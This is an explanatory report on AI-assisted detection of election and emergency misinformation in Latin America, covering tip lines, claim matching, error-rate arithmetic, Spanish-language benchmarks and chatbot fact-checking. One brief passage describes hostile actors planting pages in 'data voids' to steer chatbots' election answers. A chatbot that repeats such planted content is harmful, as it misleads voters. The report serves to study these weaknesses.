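# AI-assisted detection of political and emergency misinformation in Latin American elections

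## What the tools do and how their errors are measured

AI-assisted misinformation detection uses software to find false or misleading claims among large numbers of messages, match them with existing corrections and, on some platforms, label, hide or delete them. In Latin America, fact-checkers, electoral authorities and social media companies all do some of this work.

Fact-checkers investigate public claims and publish reasoned verdicts. Chequeado has done so in Argentina since 2010, and it coordinates LatamChequea, a network of 47 organisations in 21 countries, according to *Desinformación electoral* (Martinetti, Slipczuk and Sohr, 2024). *Desinformación en tiempos electorales* (Hernández Pérez and Guzmán Contreras, 2025) catalogued responses to false claims in presidential elections in Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico between 2018 and 2023, and fact-checking was the most common.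 Electoral authorities also respond to false claims. Chile's electoral service kept a public archive of false stories that its staff had refuted, and Mexico's electoral institute, the INE, has a tip line, a messaging account to which anyone can send content for checking. The line can pass fact-checks from partner newsrooms on to the people who write in, according to *Mexican election agency and news organizations leverage Check*, published by Meedan, the non-profit whose Check software runs many such lines. Among the platforms, the short-video app Kwai worked with the Colombian fact-checker La Silla Vacía in the 2022 election.

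Researchers usually separate misinformation from disinformation by intent. Alves Brito (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y elecciones*, follows the OECD in reserving "disinformation" for falsehoods spread deliberately to cause harm or for gain. Misinformation is the wider term and covers any false or misleading content, regardless of intent. In Spanish, *desinformación* often covers both. Martinetti and colleagues, for example, include people who mistakenly connect two unrelated events. A program can hardly make the distinction, because a forged tally sheet is the same image file whether a party posts it or a worried relative forwards it. The tools therefore detect misinformation at best, and calling something disinformation takes a separate inquiry into who made it and why.

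### Why detection is hard

Much of the material travels in private chats that outsiders cannot see. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so neither the company nor researchers can scan their text. This matters because people in the region use WhatsApp for news. In Colombia, 35% of respondents to a 2025 survey got news on WhatsApp, second only to Facebook at 47%. Ríos Tobar, Liendo and Vera (2026) collect these figures in *Desinformación electoral en Colombia* and add that people are less sceptical of what friends or relatives send. A rumour can also move between channels, starting on an open network, spreading through an influencer and ending in a family chat, where it is taken as established fact.

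Fact-checkers have little time to work during election campaigns. Colombia held the first round of its presidential election on 31 May 2026 and the run-off on 21 June, which gave them three weeks to deal with misinformation from the first round. Sometimes they have only hours. On the eve of the 2025 election in the city of Buenos Aires, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidates were withdrawing. Alves Brito reports that the video had already gone viral on several platforms by the time the denials came.

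Unlike elections, emergencies such as earthquakes and epidemics have no set date, and there may be no earlier fact-check to compare with the first false claims about them. Demand for answers also jumps. Poynter reported that in July 2020 the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es added a chatbot to its WhatsApp tip line to keep up with questions about COVID-19.

### The falsehoods that keep coming back

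Electoral misinformation is repetitive, which makes it easier to search for automatically. In 2022 LatamChequea, working with UNESCO and the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights, listed ten recurring types, which Martinetti and colleagues updated with cases from 2023 and 2024. Four of the ten allege a rigged vote: small irregularities presented as proof of fraud, plots by the authorities, ballots cast for the dead, and voting by ineligible people. Another three mislead people about voting itself, through invented rules on what spoils a ballot, wrong advice about documents, or rumours of chaos on polling day. The other three are fake polls, invented statements by candidates, and false stories about votes from abroad. Falsehoods about candidates and polls are most common during the campaign, those about voting procedures on polling day, and fraud claims during the count.

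The simplest case is an altered picture of a real document. In 2023 the party of the Guatemalan presidential candidate Sandra Torres posted a picture of a tally sheet as evidence that the vote had been stolen. La Linterna, an alliance of fact-checkers, found the original document and showed that someone had altered the picture.

Many fraud stories, however, rest on authentic papers. In June 2026, posts in Colombia alleged more votes than voters by taking out of context a poll workers' record from an E-14, the form on which each polling station enters its count, as CE Noticias Financieras' *#ElFiltro* (2026) reported. Three weeks earlier, La Silla Vacía had published a check with a headline that began "otra vez" ("once again") and stated that forms with errors do not prove fraud. Observers from the Organization of American States, the OEA (2026), cited this check in their report on the run-off.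 Ríos Tobar and colleagues explain that fraud requires intent and must be systematic enough to alter the outcome, which such posts leave out. A tired poll worker who writes a 7 like a 1 meets neither condition. Software that compares images could catch the Guatemalan sheet once someone had found the original, but it would not flag a genuine E-14, because the falsehood is in the caption.

Fake polls use the names of real organizations. In August 2026 an account posing as Peru's national elections board, the JNE, published supposed surveys of voters in Cusco. Sanchez Bustamante (2026), in *Suplantan al JNE para difundir falsas encuestas*, noted that the surveys lacked an author and a technical sheet, both of which Peruvian electoral rules require, and that the account was new and had 79 followers. Her checks from earlier that month, *Son falsas estas encuestas de intención de voto atribuidas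 a Ipsos* and *Suplantan a Datum para difundir falsas encuestas*, covered fake polls attributed to two polling firms, Ipsos and Datum.

Invented statements often circulate only as screenshots. During Argentina's 2023 campaign, a fake tweet went viral in which Victoria Villarruel, Javier Milei's running mate, supposedly said she was sorry for diabetics, "pero con mi plata no" ("but not with my money"). To debunk it, a fact-checker has to prove that the post never existed, which is slower than finding an original.

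Estimates of how common each type of misinformation is depend on who does the counting. In Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, a quarter of the misinformation that fact-checkers analysed cast unfounded suspicion on postal votes, votes from abroad or the count, according to Verificat's *29N* (2026). That figure covers only what the fact-checkers chose to examine, and nobody has an equivalent figure for everything that circulated.

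### One message, from phone to verdict

On 4 June 2026, four days after Colombia's first round, Maldita.es logged a claim from the social network Threads that someone had modified the electoral software twice on 26 May. The claim also said that phantom identity cards and polling tables without witnesses would reveal a fraud of 635,000 votes in favour of Abelardo de la Espriella, who had come first. Maldita.es' *El 26 de mayo se modificó el software electoral dos veces* (2026) is an open case with a date, a link and tags such as "fraude electoral" and "software", but no verdict yet. Suppose the same claim reaches a woman in Cali as a two-minute WhatsApp voice note from a cousin.

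*Collection* depends on people forwarding messages they doubt to a tip line, since no program can fetch the messages from their phones. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, proposed this kind of crowdsourcing because there was no easy way to check encrypted messages at scale. They tested its usefulness by comparing tips from India's 2019 election with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. When a message arrives, a bot acknowledges and files it automatically. Tip lines automate this step because of the volume of messages. In one Indian election, the public submitted more than 70,000 links, claims and memes in eight weeks, or about 1,250 a day, according to *Check uses automation to improve fact-checking during elections*. Some lines accept more than text and audio. Factchequeado (2026), a service for Spanish speakers in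 the United States, lets people send posts and reels to its chatbot on Instagram.

*Transcription* is automatic too. Speech recognition turns the voice note into text, and a similar program extracts the words from a picture or screenshot. If the software transcribes 635,000 as 65,000, every later step uses the wrong number.

*Claim detection* picks out the sentences that someone could check. It drops the cousin's greeting and his outrage and keeps the sentence about 26 May. El Cronista described how Chequeado's developers built such a detector for Chequeabot, their in-house suite of tools. They extracted linguistic features from each sentence, such as verb tense and whether it was a statement or a question. They then marked the checkable sentences in speeches the organisation had already checked, and trained a model on them to estimate the probability that a new sentence is checkable. The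 output ranks sentences by whether they are worth checking, so a sentence's high score is not evidence that it is true or false.

*Claim matching* looks for an existing fact-check on the same claim. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then measures the distance between the new message and every earlier fact-check. If the closest fact-check is within a set distance, the system can send it to the user automatically. Platforms similarly compare images and videos against matching banks, which store digital fingerprints of banned files.

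The voice note from Cali tests this weak point well. Rumours about Colombia's vote-counting software also circulated in 2022, so an archive may well contain a fact-check with nearly the same wording. But an article about the 2022 software cannot establish what happened on 26 May 2026. If the limit for a match is loose, the woman gets a confident answer about the wrong election. If it is strict, the system misses paraphrases and people have to answer the same rumour by hand repeatedly.

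If there is no good match, the claim goes to a person for the *verdict*, but someone first has to decide whether it is worth the time. Martinetti and colleagues name two usual criteria: how many people the content has reached and how much damage it could do if believed. For content that has reached few people, they suggest publishing a correction that people can find by searching, but not promoting it, which seems sensible for an account with 79 followers.

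The checker then splits the voice note into its separate claims. Tobaria (2026), in *Registraduría asegura que censo electoral y softwares no fueron modificados*, reported on 5 June that the Registraduría, the body that runs Colombia's elections, had presented technical verifications of the software and denied any change to the programs or the voter roll. Because the Registraduría is the accused party, a careful checker also looks for independent evidence. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) on the first round reports that judges and notaries establish the official result by hand from paper protocols, with the candidates' lawyers watching, and that the software only collates and publishes those figures. Scans of the protocols went online within hours, so anyone can compare them with the totals. The claim about phantom identity cards needs separate evidence.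 Before closing the roll, the Registraduría had also removed 47,604 entries of people it presumed dead. It takes a person who reads beyond the claim to see that a post stating "the roll was changed before the election" would be true in a sense unrelated to fraud.

The next step after the verdict depends on the channel. On WhatsApp, the woman gets a reply, and the next person who forwards the note gets one automatically, because the new check is now in the archive. The cousin's other contacts get nothing. For the copy on Threads, the platform can attach a *label*, which leaves the post up with a warning or a link; crowd-written Community Notes are a variant. It can also *demote* the post, so that fewer people see it in their feeds, or *remove* it. Either people or programs can make these decisions. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* (Becker Castellaro, Carvalho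 and colleagues, 2025), all social media platforms widely use AI to rank and moderate content. A platform can also skip most of the steps above and let a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories such as "probably false" and "probably true", trigger the measure directly, which makes the classifier's error rates matter much more.

### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

A detection tool can fail by missing a false post or by flagging a legitimate one. Three measures describe how often it does so:

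- **Recall** is the share of all false items that the tool finds.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are false.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of legitimate items that the tool wrongly flags.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, and mixing them up can have serious consequences. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts are false, a tool with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate will flag 9,000 false posts and 49,500 accurate ones. Its precision is therefore only about 15%, although its recall and false positive rate both seem respectable.

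| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate posts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The tool flags 58,500 posts, and 9,000 of them are false. Its precision is 9,000 / 58,500, or about 15%. More than five in six of the flagged posts are legitimate, because 5% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a small one. In general, with p for the share of false posts, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

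precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

The share p, often called the base rate, depends on the posts being checked rather than on the tool, and it can affect precision more than the tool's own error rates do. The same tool has a precision of about 95% on a test set that is half false and half true, as many laboratory sets roughly are, but only 49% at a base rate of 5%. To reach 90% precision on the million posts above without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

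Accuracy, the share of all posts that a tool sorts correctly, is misleading here because a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, higher than the example tool's 95%.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing about the false posts that the tool missed. The 941,500 unflagged posts include 1,000 false ones, or about one in 940, so a reviewer would have to read about 9,400 at random to find ten. On WhatsApp, nobody can draw such a sample. Estimating precision only requires checking the posts that the tool flagged. A report that gives only precision may describe a tool that finds few of the false posts.

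Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged posts. If they go to human reviewers, the tool is useful because reviewers can find 90% of the false posts by reading 6% of all posts, and about one in six or seven of the posts they read is false, instead of one in a hundred. The queue may still be too long. At two minutes a post, 58,500 posts take 1,950 hours, so a small newsroom would read only the most viral or highest-scoring ones. With human review, a wrongly flagged post takes two minutes of a reviewer's time and does not affect its author.

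If the same tool removed posts automatically, it would delete 49,500 legitimate posts along with 9,000 false ones, or 5.5 legitimate posts for each false one. This is justified only if leaving up an average false post does more than 5.5 times the harm of taking down an average legitimate one. Most classifiers give each post a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off above which the tool acts. Raising the cut-off flags fewer legitimate posts but misses more false ones. No cut-off avoids this trade-off, although an operator can use a low one for review and a very high one for removal.

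### When the price of an error changes

The 5.5 in that calculation is fixed, but the harms on either side of it change. Missed falsehoods do more harm as polling day approaches. A false post missed a week before the vote can still be corrected, but the Macri video appeared when there was almost no time for a correction. A voter who stays at home because of a false message about documents cannot vote the day after.

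Wrongful removals also do more harm as an election nears, which the argument for stricter filters in the last days tends to leave out. An appeal that takes five days does little for a candidate whose post disappeared on the Friday before a Sunday election. After the polls close, accurate reports of errors on tally forms are among the posts most likely to resemble fraud rumours. Colombia publishes its protocols partly so that the parties can find such errors and ask for corrections. A filter that deleted every post about a faulty E-14 form would hinder the scrutiny that makes the count credible. Because missed falsehoods and wrongful removals both do more harm in the final days, there is a better case then for measures that can be reversed quickly, such as a label or a temporary demotion, and for more reviewers.

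In a disaster, the harms can be physical. A false evacuation order can send people onto the wrong road, and wrongly removing a post that asks for help at a particular address may leave someone trapped under a building. Verdicts are also less reliable, because in the first hours the authorities themselves may not know whether a dam has failed, and a claim that a checker marks as unfounded at noon can prove right by evening. Martinetti and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance how to handle each kind of content, because it is hard to think calmly during a crisis or in the last days of a campaign.

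### What different kinds of evidence can show

Controlled tests run a tool on items that people have already judged true or false. They are the best source for recall, precision and false positive rates, though these figures always depend on the mix of true and false items that the testers chose. Analyses of social media data show what circulated in public, who shared it and how far it spread, but they can't cover private chats. Colombia's domestic observers do this kind of monitoring, for instance, and MOE's *Informe para la Décima Quinta Comisión Nacional de Coordinación y Seguimiento* (2026) has a chapter on the online conversation around the presidential vote.

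Fact-checkers' and authorities' reports on their own tools show that a tool exists, what it does and how much it handles, but they seldom include an error rate and rarely show what effect the answers had. A representative of the news agency AFP, which has run tip lines in Mexico and Brazil, told Poynter (2022) that "we can never know how a fact check we send is received". Platform logs record very large numbers of labels, removals and appeals, using the company's own definitions. A case record, such as a court file or a documented takedown, can prove that a particular error happened and how, but even a hundred such records can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many decisions they came from. Surveys measure whether voters trust the checkers and think them fair. Testing whether a label or a correction changes what voters believe requires an experiment that shows it to a randomly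 chosen group of them and not to the rest.

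## Controlled tests of text classifiers and claim matching in Spanish

Most controlled tests of Spanish-language tools are shared tasks, contests in which organisers publish labelled examples, research teams use them to build programs, and the organisers score each program on further examples whose labels they have withheld. In some contests, teams build a classifier that sorts whole articles into fake and genuine, and in others they build a program that finds the fact-check already published on a claim. Programs have been much better at finding fact-checks than at classifying articles, largely because a classifier that uses only an article's text has nothing to check it against.

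### From word counts to BETO

To build a classifier, researchers collect articles, label each one by hand and set some aside for testing. A program converts the rest into numbers and adjusts its settings until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Researchers then judge the classifier by its score on the articles they set aside.

The simplest way to convert an article into numbers is to count its words. Each article becomes a row of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. A method called tf-idf gives less weight to words that appear in many of the articles, so "gobierno" ("government") counts for little and "compártelo" ("share it") for more. A standard algorithm then learns which weighted counts tend to go with which label. One such algorithm, the random forest, builds hundreds of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on the counts, and takes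 a majority vote. None of these steps uses word order, so "Morena acusa al PRI de comprar votos" and "El PRI acusa a Morena de comprar votos" produce almost the same counts, even though they accuse opposite Mexican parties of buying votes.

BETO, a Spanish version of Google's language model BERT, does take word order into account. Its developers set its roughly 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, by training it to predict hidden words in a large body of Spanish text. The trained model uses different numbers to represent "boleta" in a sentence about voting than in one about school grades. Researchers then continue the training on their own labelled articles. This step, called fine-tuning, can work with a few thousand examples or fewer because the model already encodes a good deal about Spanish.

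The contests usually report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a test set that is half fake, a useful classifier has to score an F1 above 0.67 for the fake class. A program that called every item fake would reach 0.67, with perfect recall and a precision of 0.5.

### The Mexican corpus and its first test abroad

*Detection of fake news in a new corpus for the Spanish language* (Posadas-Durán, Gómez-Adorno and colleagues, 2019) introduced what was apparently the first Spanish corpus for detecting fake news. The corpus has 971 Mexican news items, 480 of them fake, from January to July 2018, which included the campaign for that year's presidential election. Politics is the largest of its nine topics, with 323 items. The best method tested classified 77% of the test items correctly.

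Aragón, Jarquín-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) explain in *Overview of MEX-A3T at IberLEF 2020* that labellers counted an item as fake if reliable sites contradicted it or if they found no evidence for it beyond the original source. A small outlet's true scoop could therefore be labelled fake, and every later user of the corpus inherits this weakness. Their contest used 676 of the items for training and the other 295 for testing. The best system reached an F1 of 0.86, averaged over the fake and genuine classes, according to ODESIA's *Fake news detection*, a results page hosted by Spain's distance-learning university.

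*Overview of FakeDeS at IberLEF 2021* (Gómez-Adorno, Posadas-Durán and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder contest the following year. Teams could train on all 971 Mexican items, but the test used 572 new ones, half of them fake, from November 2020 to March 2021. The new items came from sources in Mexico and 13 other countries, including Argentina, Colombia, Peru, Venezuela and Spain. Of these items, 237 were about COVID-19, which did not yet exist when the 2018 articles were written.

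The best of the 21 teams scored an F1 of 0.77 and classified 438 of the 572 items correctly. The organisers' fine-tuned BETO model, which was pretrained on Spanish, scored 0.73 and their word-count model scored 0.72, so the pretraining added very little. Eight teams scored below 0.67 and would have scored higher by labelling every item fake.

Scores had thus fallen by about 0.09 in a year, although the teams had 44% more training items. The scores by topic do not support the pandemic as the explanation. The winning system had an F1 of 0.78 on COVID-19 and 0.74 on politics, for which it had hundreds of training examples. The average across all systems was 0.66 on COVID-19 and 0.68 on politics.

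The test items also came from new countries and were more than two years newer than the training items. They differed in form too, since 90 of the 286 fakes were social media posts, mostly from Facebook and WhatsApp, while the genuine items all came from established news sites. The organisers published no scores by country, so it is unknown how much worse a classifier trained on Mexican texts does on Argentine or Colombian ones.

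### Training in English instead

Far more labelled fake news exists in English than in Spanish, so a simple solution would be to train a classifier on the English data and translate Spanish articles before classifying them. Martínez-Gallego, Álvarez-Ortiz and Arias-Londoño (2021), in *Fake News Detection in Spanish Using Deep Learning Techniques*, tested this at the Universidad de Antioquia in Colombia. They had 51,233 examples in English and 2,571 in Spanish, which they got by combining the Mexican corpus with another public set of 1,600 items.

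The best model trained and tested in English was right 98% of the time. Models trained on English were only 52% to 57% accurate on Spanish articles translated with Google's software, barely better than chance. Adding 2,500 translated articles to the training set raised one model's accuracy to 70%, but left only 71 articles to test it on. Among models trained in Spanish, BETO combined with another neural network and a random forest on word counts both reached 80%.

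Martínez-Gallego and colleagues attribute the failure to translation errors and the smaller vocabulary of the translated articles. But the experiment also changed the publishers, countries and subjects. A model that had learned to recognise falsehood should have kept some of its skill despite these changes. Much of the 98% probably came from recognising characteristics of the particular English-language sites in the training data.

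Their BETO model caught 76% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine ones. If only 1% of articles in circulation were fake, its precision would be about 5%, or roughly 18 false alarms for every fake article it caught.

### A well-written falsehood

The organisers of the 2020 and 2021 contests both noted that the systems described by teams relied on style, meaning features of the writing such as vocabulary, capital letters and length. None of these teams searched the web or consulted a collection of facts. Style does carry some information, because someone inventing a scandal for Facebook often writes differently from a news agency.

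If a newspaper correctly reported that the Registraduría removed 47,604 entries from Colombia's voter roll, and someone copied the article but changed the number to 476,040, both versions would have the same style. The organisers of the 2021 contest stripped numbers from the text before training their baseline models, so those models would have received two identical articles. A model that kept the numbers would detect the difference, but nothing in either article would show which figure was right.

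Style can also make genuine articles look fake to a classifier. Only two of the 572 items in the 2021 test were misclassified by all 21 teams' systems, and both were genuine articles debunking rumours. One, from El Mundo, had a headline beginning "No, no ha habido un misterioso apagón en el Vaticano" ("No, there has not been a mysterious blackout in the Vatican"). The other, from El Comercio, was about a false story of an employee's revenge on her boss. A debunking has to repeat the rumour's words, so a platform that let such a classifier remove posts would risk deleting corrections along with rumours.

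*Overview of FLARES at IberLEF 2024* (Sepúlveda-Torres, Bonet-Jover and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spanish contest with the narrower aim of assessing "language-based reliability", which concerns how a news text is worded. Such assessments could help an editor find vague or overheated passages, as long as nobody treats them as verdicts on whether the text is true.

Classifiers have since scored much higher on Latin American data, but the same doubt applies to these results. *Fake news detection in a real world Spanish dataset*, by researchers at the Universidad de Lima in Peru, reports 96% accuracy for its best model on items the researchers collected from digital newspapers and social media. If the genuine items came mostly from newspapers and the fakes mostly from social media, a model could score well just by distinguishing newspaper text from social media text. Omdena, an organisation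 that runs collaborative AI projects, gathered 3,092 political articles and tweets from Mexico, Colombia and El Salvador and drew both its training and test sets from that pool. Training on Mexico and Colombia and testing on El Salvador would be more informative, because it would mimic a newsroom adopting a tool from abroad.

The problem extends beyond Spanish. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Electoral Disinformation on Social Media* (2026), a systematic review of 557 journal articles, found that high accuracy figures are hard to compare and potentially misleading. One reason is topic leakage, in which the training and test sets share subjects, so a model can score well by recognising the subject. Another is context shift, a change of time, place or platform between the test and real use. The review covered only articles in English, which excluded work published in Spanish or Portuguese.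 *Defining the Role(s) of AI in Disinformation Research*, Grub and Humprecht's review of 123 works, also found little evidence on how well detection models perform outside the laboratory.

To judge whether a claim is true, a program must compare it with evidence and decide whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. Training data for this task are scarce in Spanish, so Chung, Cobo and Serna (2025), in *Beyond Translation*, had a language model write claims to fit or contradict sentences from Wikipedia, producing 700,268 Spanish pairs. Adding such synthetic pairs to the training data raised the F1 score on one translated Spanish test only from 0.730 to 0.734. Wikipedia is also of limited use for checking new rumours, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. For repeated rumours, the best source is often an earlier fact-check.

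### Isolating the claim

A program has to find a claim before it can look it up. Claim detectors, including the one in Chequeabot, are also classifiers, and are limited by the labels in their training data. CheckThat!, an annual series of contests on automated fact-checking, has provided Spanish data for claim detection since 2021. ODESIA describes the 2023 set as tweets and transcripts of politicians from Spain on COVID-19, climate change and technology, labelled by professional fact-checkers. The set therefore contains no examples of a Bolivian candidate's statements or an Argentine radio interview, and elections were not among its topics.

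In 2025, CheckThat! added a task called claim normalisation, which involves rewriting a rambling post as the one sentence that a fact-checker would check. The two-minute voice note in Cali, once transcribed, would become something like "El software electoral fue modificado dos veces el 26 de mayo" ("The electoral software was modified twice on 26 May"). The Spanish data consisted of 3,458 posts for training, each paired with the claim as a fact-checker had worded it, and another 439 for testing (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization*).

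*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2025) reports a best score of 0.61 for Spanish and 0.46 for English. The scores use METEOR, which measures how closely the words of the output match those of the fact-checker's sentence, not the percentage of correct answers. If "no" were added before "fue modificado" in the example, the score would stay high even though the claim would be reversed. The two languages had different posts and different fact-checkers, so the gap does not show that the task is easier in Spanish. The winning team in Spanish looked for similar posts in the training data and reused the claims already written for them, which works best where the same rumours keep returning.

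The same contest also had a Spanish task that included evidence. For each claim containing numbers or dates, teams received the 100 most relevant pieces of text from a web collection and had to label the claim "true", "false" or "conflicting". The organisers excluded fact-checking sites from the web search so that systems could not copy their verdicts. Four teams entered in Spanish, compared with eleven in English.

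### Matching as a search for the nearest neighbour

The lists of numbers that a matching program compares are embeddings. A language model produces one for each sentence, usually at least several hundred numbers long, and the program computes those for the archive in advance. The fact-check whose embedding is most similar to the message's is its nearest neighbour, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine:

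similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The program treats the two lists as vectors, multiplies them number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose a Mexican voter forwards the message "Si marcas la boleta con pluma, te anulan el voto" ("If you mark the ballot with a pen, they void your vote"), and the archive holds two fact-checks. A Colombian one covers the same rumour in Colombian wording ("Si llena el tarjetón con esfero, le invalidan su voto"). A Mexican one covers a different rumour, about folding the ballot ("Si doblas la boleta, te anulan el voto"). The word-count similarities below are calculated from these sentences, but the embedding similarities are invented to show what a good model should produce.

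| Fact-check in the archive | Similarity by word counts | Similarity by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian, about pens | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Mexican, about folding | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Counting shared words picks the wrong fact-check, because the Mexican one shares seven words with the message and the Colombian one shares only "si", "el", "con" and "voto". A model trained on enough Colombian text places "esfero" near "pluma" and "tarjetón" near "boleta", so it finds the right match. With a similarity cut-off of 0.9 it would return only the Colombian fact-check, and with 0.75 it would return both. Even the right match may not answer the Mexican voter's question, because each country sets its own rules on marking ballots. Someone still needs to confirm that the correction also holds in Mexico.

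Developers improve the embeddings by training on posts already paired with their fact-checks. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, especially "hard negatives", which look alike but concern different claims, as with the folding rumour here. Some systems then use a larger language model to reorder the top 50 candidates.

### How well matching works in Spanish

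The largest recent test, *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025), gave each system 500 Spanish posts and 25,440 fact-checked claims. A system succeeded on a post if its first ten results included a correct fact-check.

| Language | Claims to search | Best team | E5 (embeddings, not fine-tuned) | BM25 (weighted word matching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 25,440 | 97.4% | 85.6% | 79.6% |
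| Portuguese | 32,598 | 92.6% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| English | 145,287 | 91.6% | 81.8% | 75.0% |

The best system failed on only 13 of the 500 Spanish posts. BM25, a decades-old word-matching formula that the organisers ran on English translations, succeeded on four in five. Another word-matching system, which used only tf-idf, did much worse, succeeding on 55% of the Spanish posts (Syed and Pedersen, *Duluth at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, 2025).

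Scores were higher for Spanish than for English, but the comparison favours Spanish because the English systems had to search almost six times as many claims and Spanish had more training posts than any other language. When posts and claims could be in different languages, the best score fell to 86%. That score is of little use for judging whether a system could match a Brazilian rumour to an Argentine fact-check, since only 26 of the 5,322 test pairs in that part of the contest linked Spanish and Portuguese.

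The 97.4% result also comes from an easier task than the one a tip line faces. A fact-check ranked tenth counts as much as one ranked first, as Lenc and colleagues point out in *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025). A journalist can skim ten headlines, but a bot that replies automatically sends the top one. Every post in the test also had a matching fact-check in the pool, so the contest did not measure how often a system would offer a wrong match for a new rumour that nobody had checked. In the first days of a scandal, most messages may be about such rumours.

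The organisers found the pairs by following links from published fact-checks, or from warnings on Facebook and Instagram, to the posts in question. This makes the test even easier, because in many cases the fact-checker wrote the claim while looking at that same post, whereas a new message will not have a fact-check written specifically about it.

### Next month's rumour, voice notes and indigenous languages

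The posts in the SemEval test end in March 2024, so its results don't measure how well a system would handle the names, parties and slang of a campaign that began later. The drop in scores in the 2021 classifier contest is a reason not to assume that the SemEval scores would hold in a later campaign. A fairer test would freeze the system and the archive on one date and use only messages from the following weeks, including messages that match nothing in the archive.

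The SemEval and claim normalisation data consist of written text, including words that software extracted from images, so the Spanish scores don't measure how many matches a system would miss because of badly transcribed voice notes. The data include no other visual content. In a sample of 100 pairs from the data behind the SemEval contest, about 15% depended on something visible in an image or video, which no text-matching program could use.

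Neither contest included Quechua, Guaraní, Aymara, Nahuatl or any other indigenous language of the Americas. SemEval covered 17 languages across its training and test sets, and the normalisation task covered 20, including Sinhala, Telugu and Punjabi. Guaraní is an official language of Paraguay, and many people there mix it with Spanish in the same sentence, which makes even automatically identifying a message's language harder.

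Results from other languages without training data vary too widely to predict how well a system would do in a new one. In the normalisation task, the best scores for such languages ranged from 0.13 for Korean to 0.53 for Telugu. Translating everything into Spanish or English first worked well for several SemEval teams, but they were translating languages with large amounts of digital text. For a Quechua voice note, both the transcription and the translation would need testing before anyone could interpret the matcher's score. The cheapest useful step would be to collect a few hundred real messages from tip lines and have native speakers pair each one with the right fact-check or mark it as having none.

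## Language models that judge claims and answer voters: tests and audits

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, can draw on what they retained from training and, in most current products, on a web search, unlike a classifier that uses only an article's text. Fact-checkers can use them to draft verdicts, and voters can ask a chatbot directly whether a post is true. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, cite survey figures showing that 10% of people across 48 countries use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

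### From memory or by searching

A language model that answers without looking anything up relies on what it retained from training. Its information about Colombian elections is spread across billions of parameters. When someone asks whether a claim is true, the model produces the answer that its training makes most likely. It has no source page to cite and no information about events after its cut-off, the date on which its training text ends.

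A typical error is an outdated answer. Before the 2024 European elections, GPT-4o said 705 seats were to be filled, which was the size of the outgoing parliament. The correct figure was 720. It made this mistake in Italian and German but not in French or Spanish. It appeared not to have gone online for either wrong answer, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024).

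A model with web search turns the question into one or more queries, sends them to a search engine, reads some of the pages that come back and writes an answer from them, usually with links. Some systems let the model answer without searching. When it does search, it may find little, or find pages that someone planted. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) uses the term "data voids" for topics with little authoritative information, which hostile actors have exploited to influence chatbots' answers. The model can also misread a good page, or link to one that does not support its answer.

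The training text of a model that ends in 2025 contains nothing about the Cali rumour of changes to Colombia's electoral software in May 2026. It contains plenty about the software rumours of 2022, so the model may well answer about those instead. With a search, the same model could have found the Registraduría's denial once the press reported it on 5 June, but it would have found much less on 4 June, when Maldita.es logged the claim.

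### A memory test in 30 languages

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 claims that fact-checkers had judged. The claims dated from 2007 to 2024 and were in 30 languages, with 23,215 in English, 8,371 in Portuguese and 3,497 in Spanish. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict" without searching. The researchers counted a claim as false if fact-checkers had rated it partly false or misleading.

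The accuracy figures must exclude claims on which a model gave no verdict, because GPT-4o's 73% accuracy and 43% no-verdict rate add up to more than 100%. The middle columns below combine the two rates to show the outcomes per 100 claims.

| Model | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 58 | 25 | 17 |
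| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 57 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 41 | 34 | 26 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53% | 34 | 30 | 37 |

GPT-4o's many refusals, which Saju and colleagues treat as a serious limitation, might be an advantage for a tip line. A person can check the claims it doesn't answer, and it was wrong on only 15 claims in 100, the fewest of the five models. The researchers also set the chance baseline at 50%, which favors the models. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false, so a program that always answered "false" might score well above 50%.

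The paper plots the Spanish results but gives no figures for them. GPT-3.5's error rates were highest in Serbian, Arabic and Polish and lowest in Dutch and German, so its Spanish rate must lie between German's 17% and Polish's 42%. That range is too wide to be much use to a Spanish-speaking newsroom.

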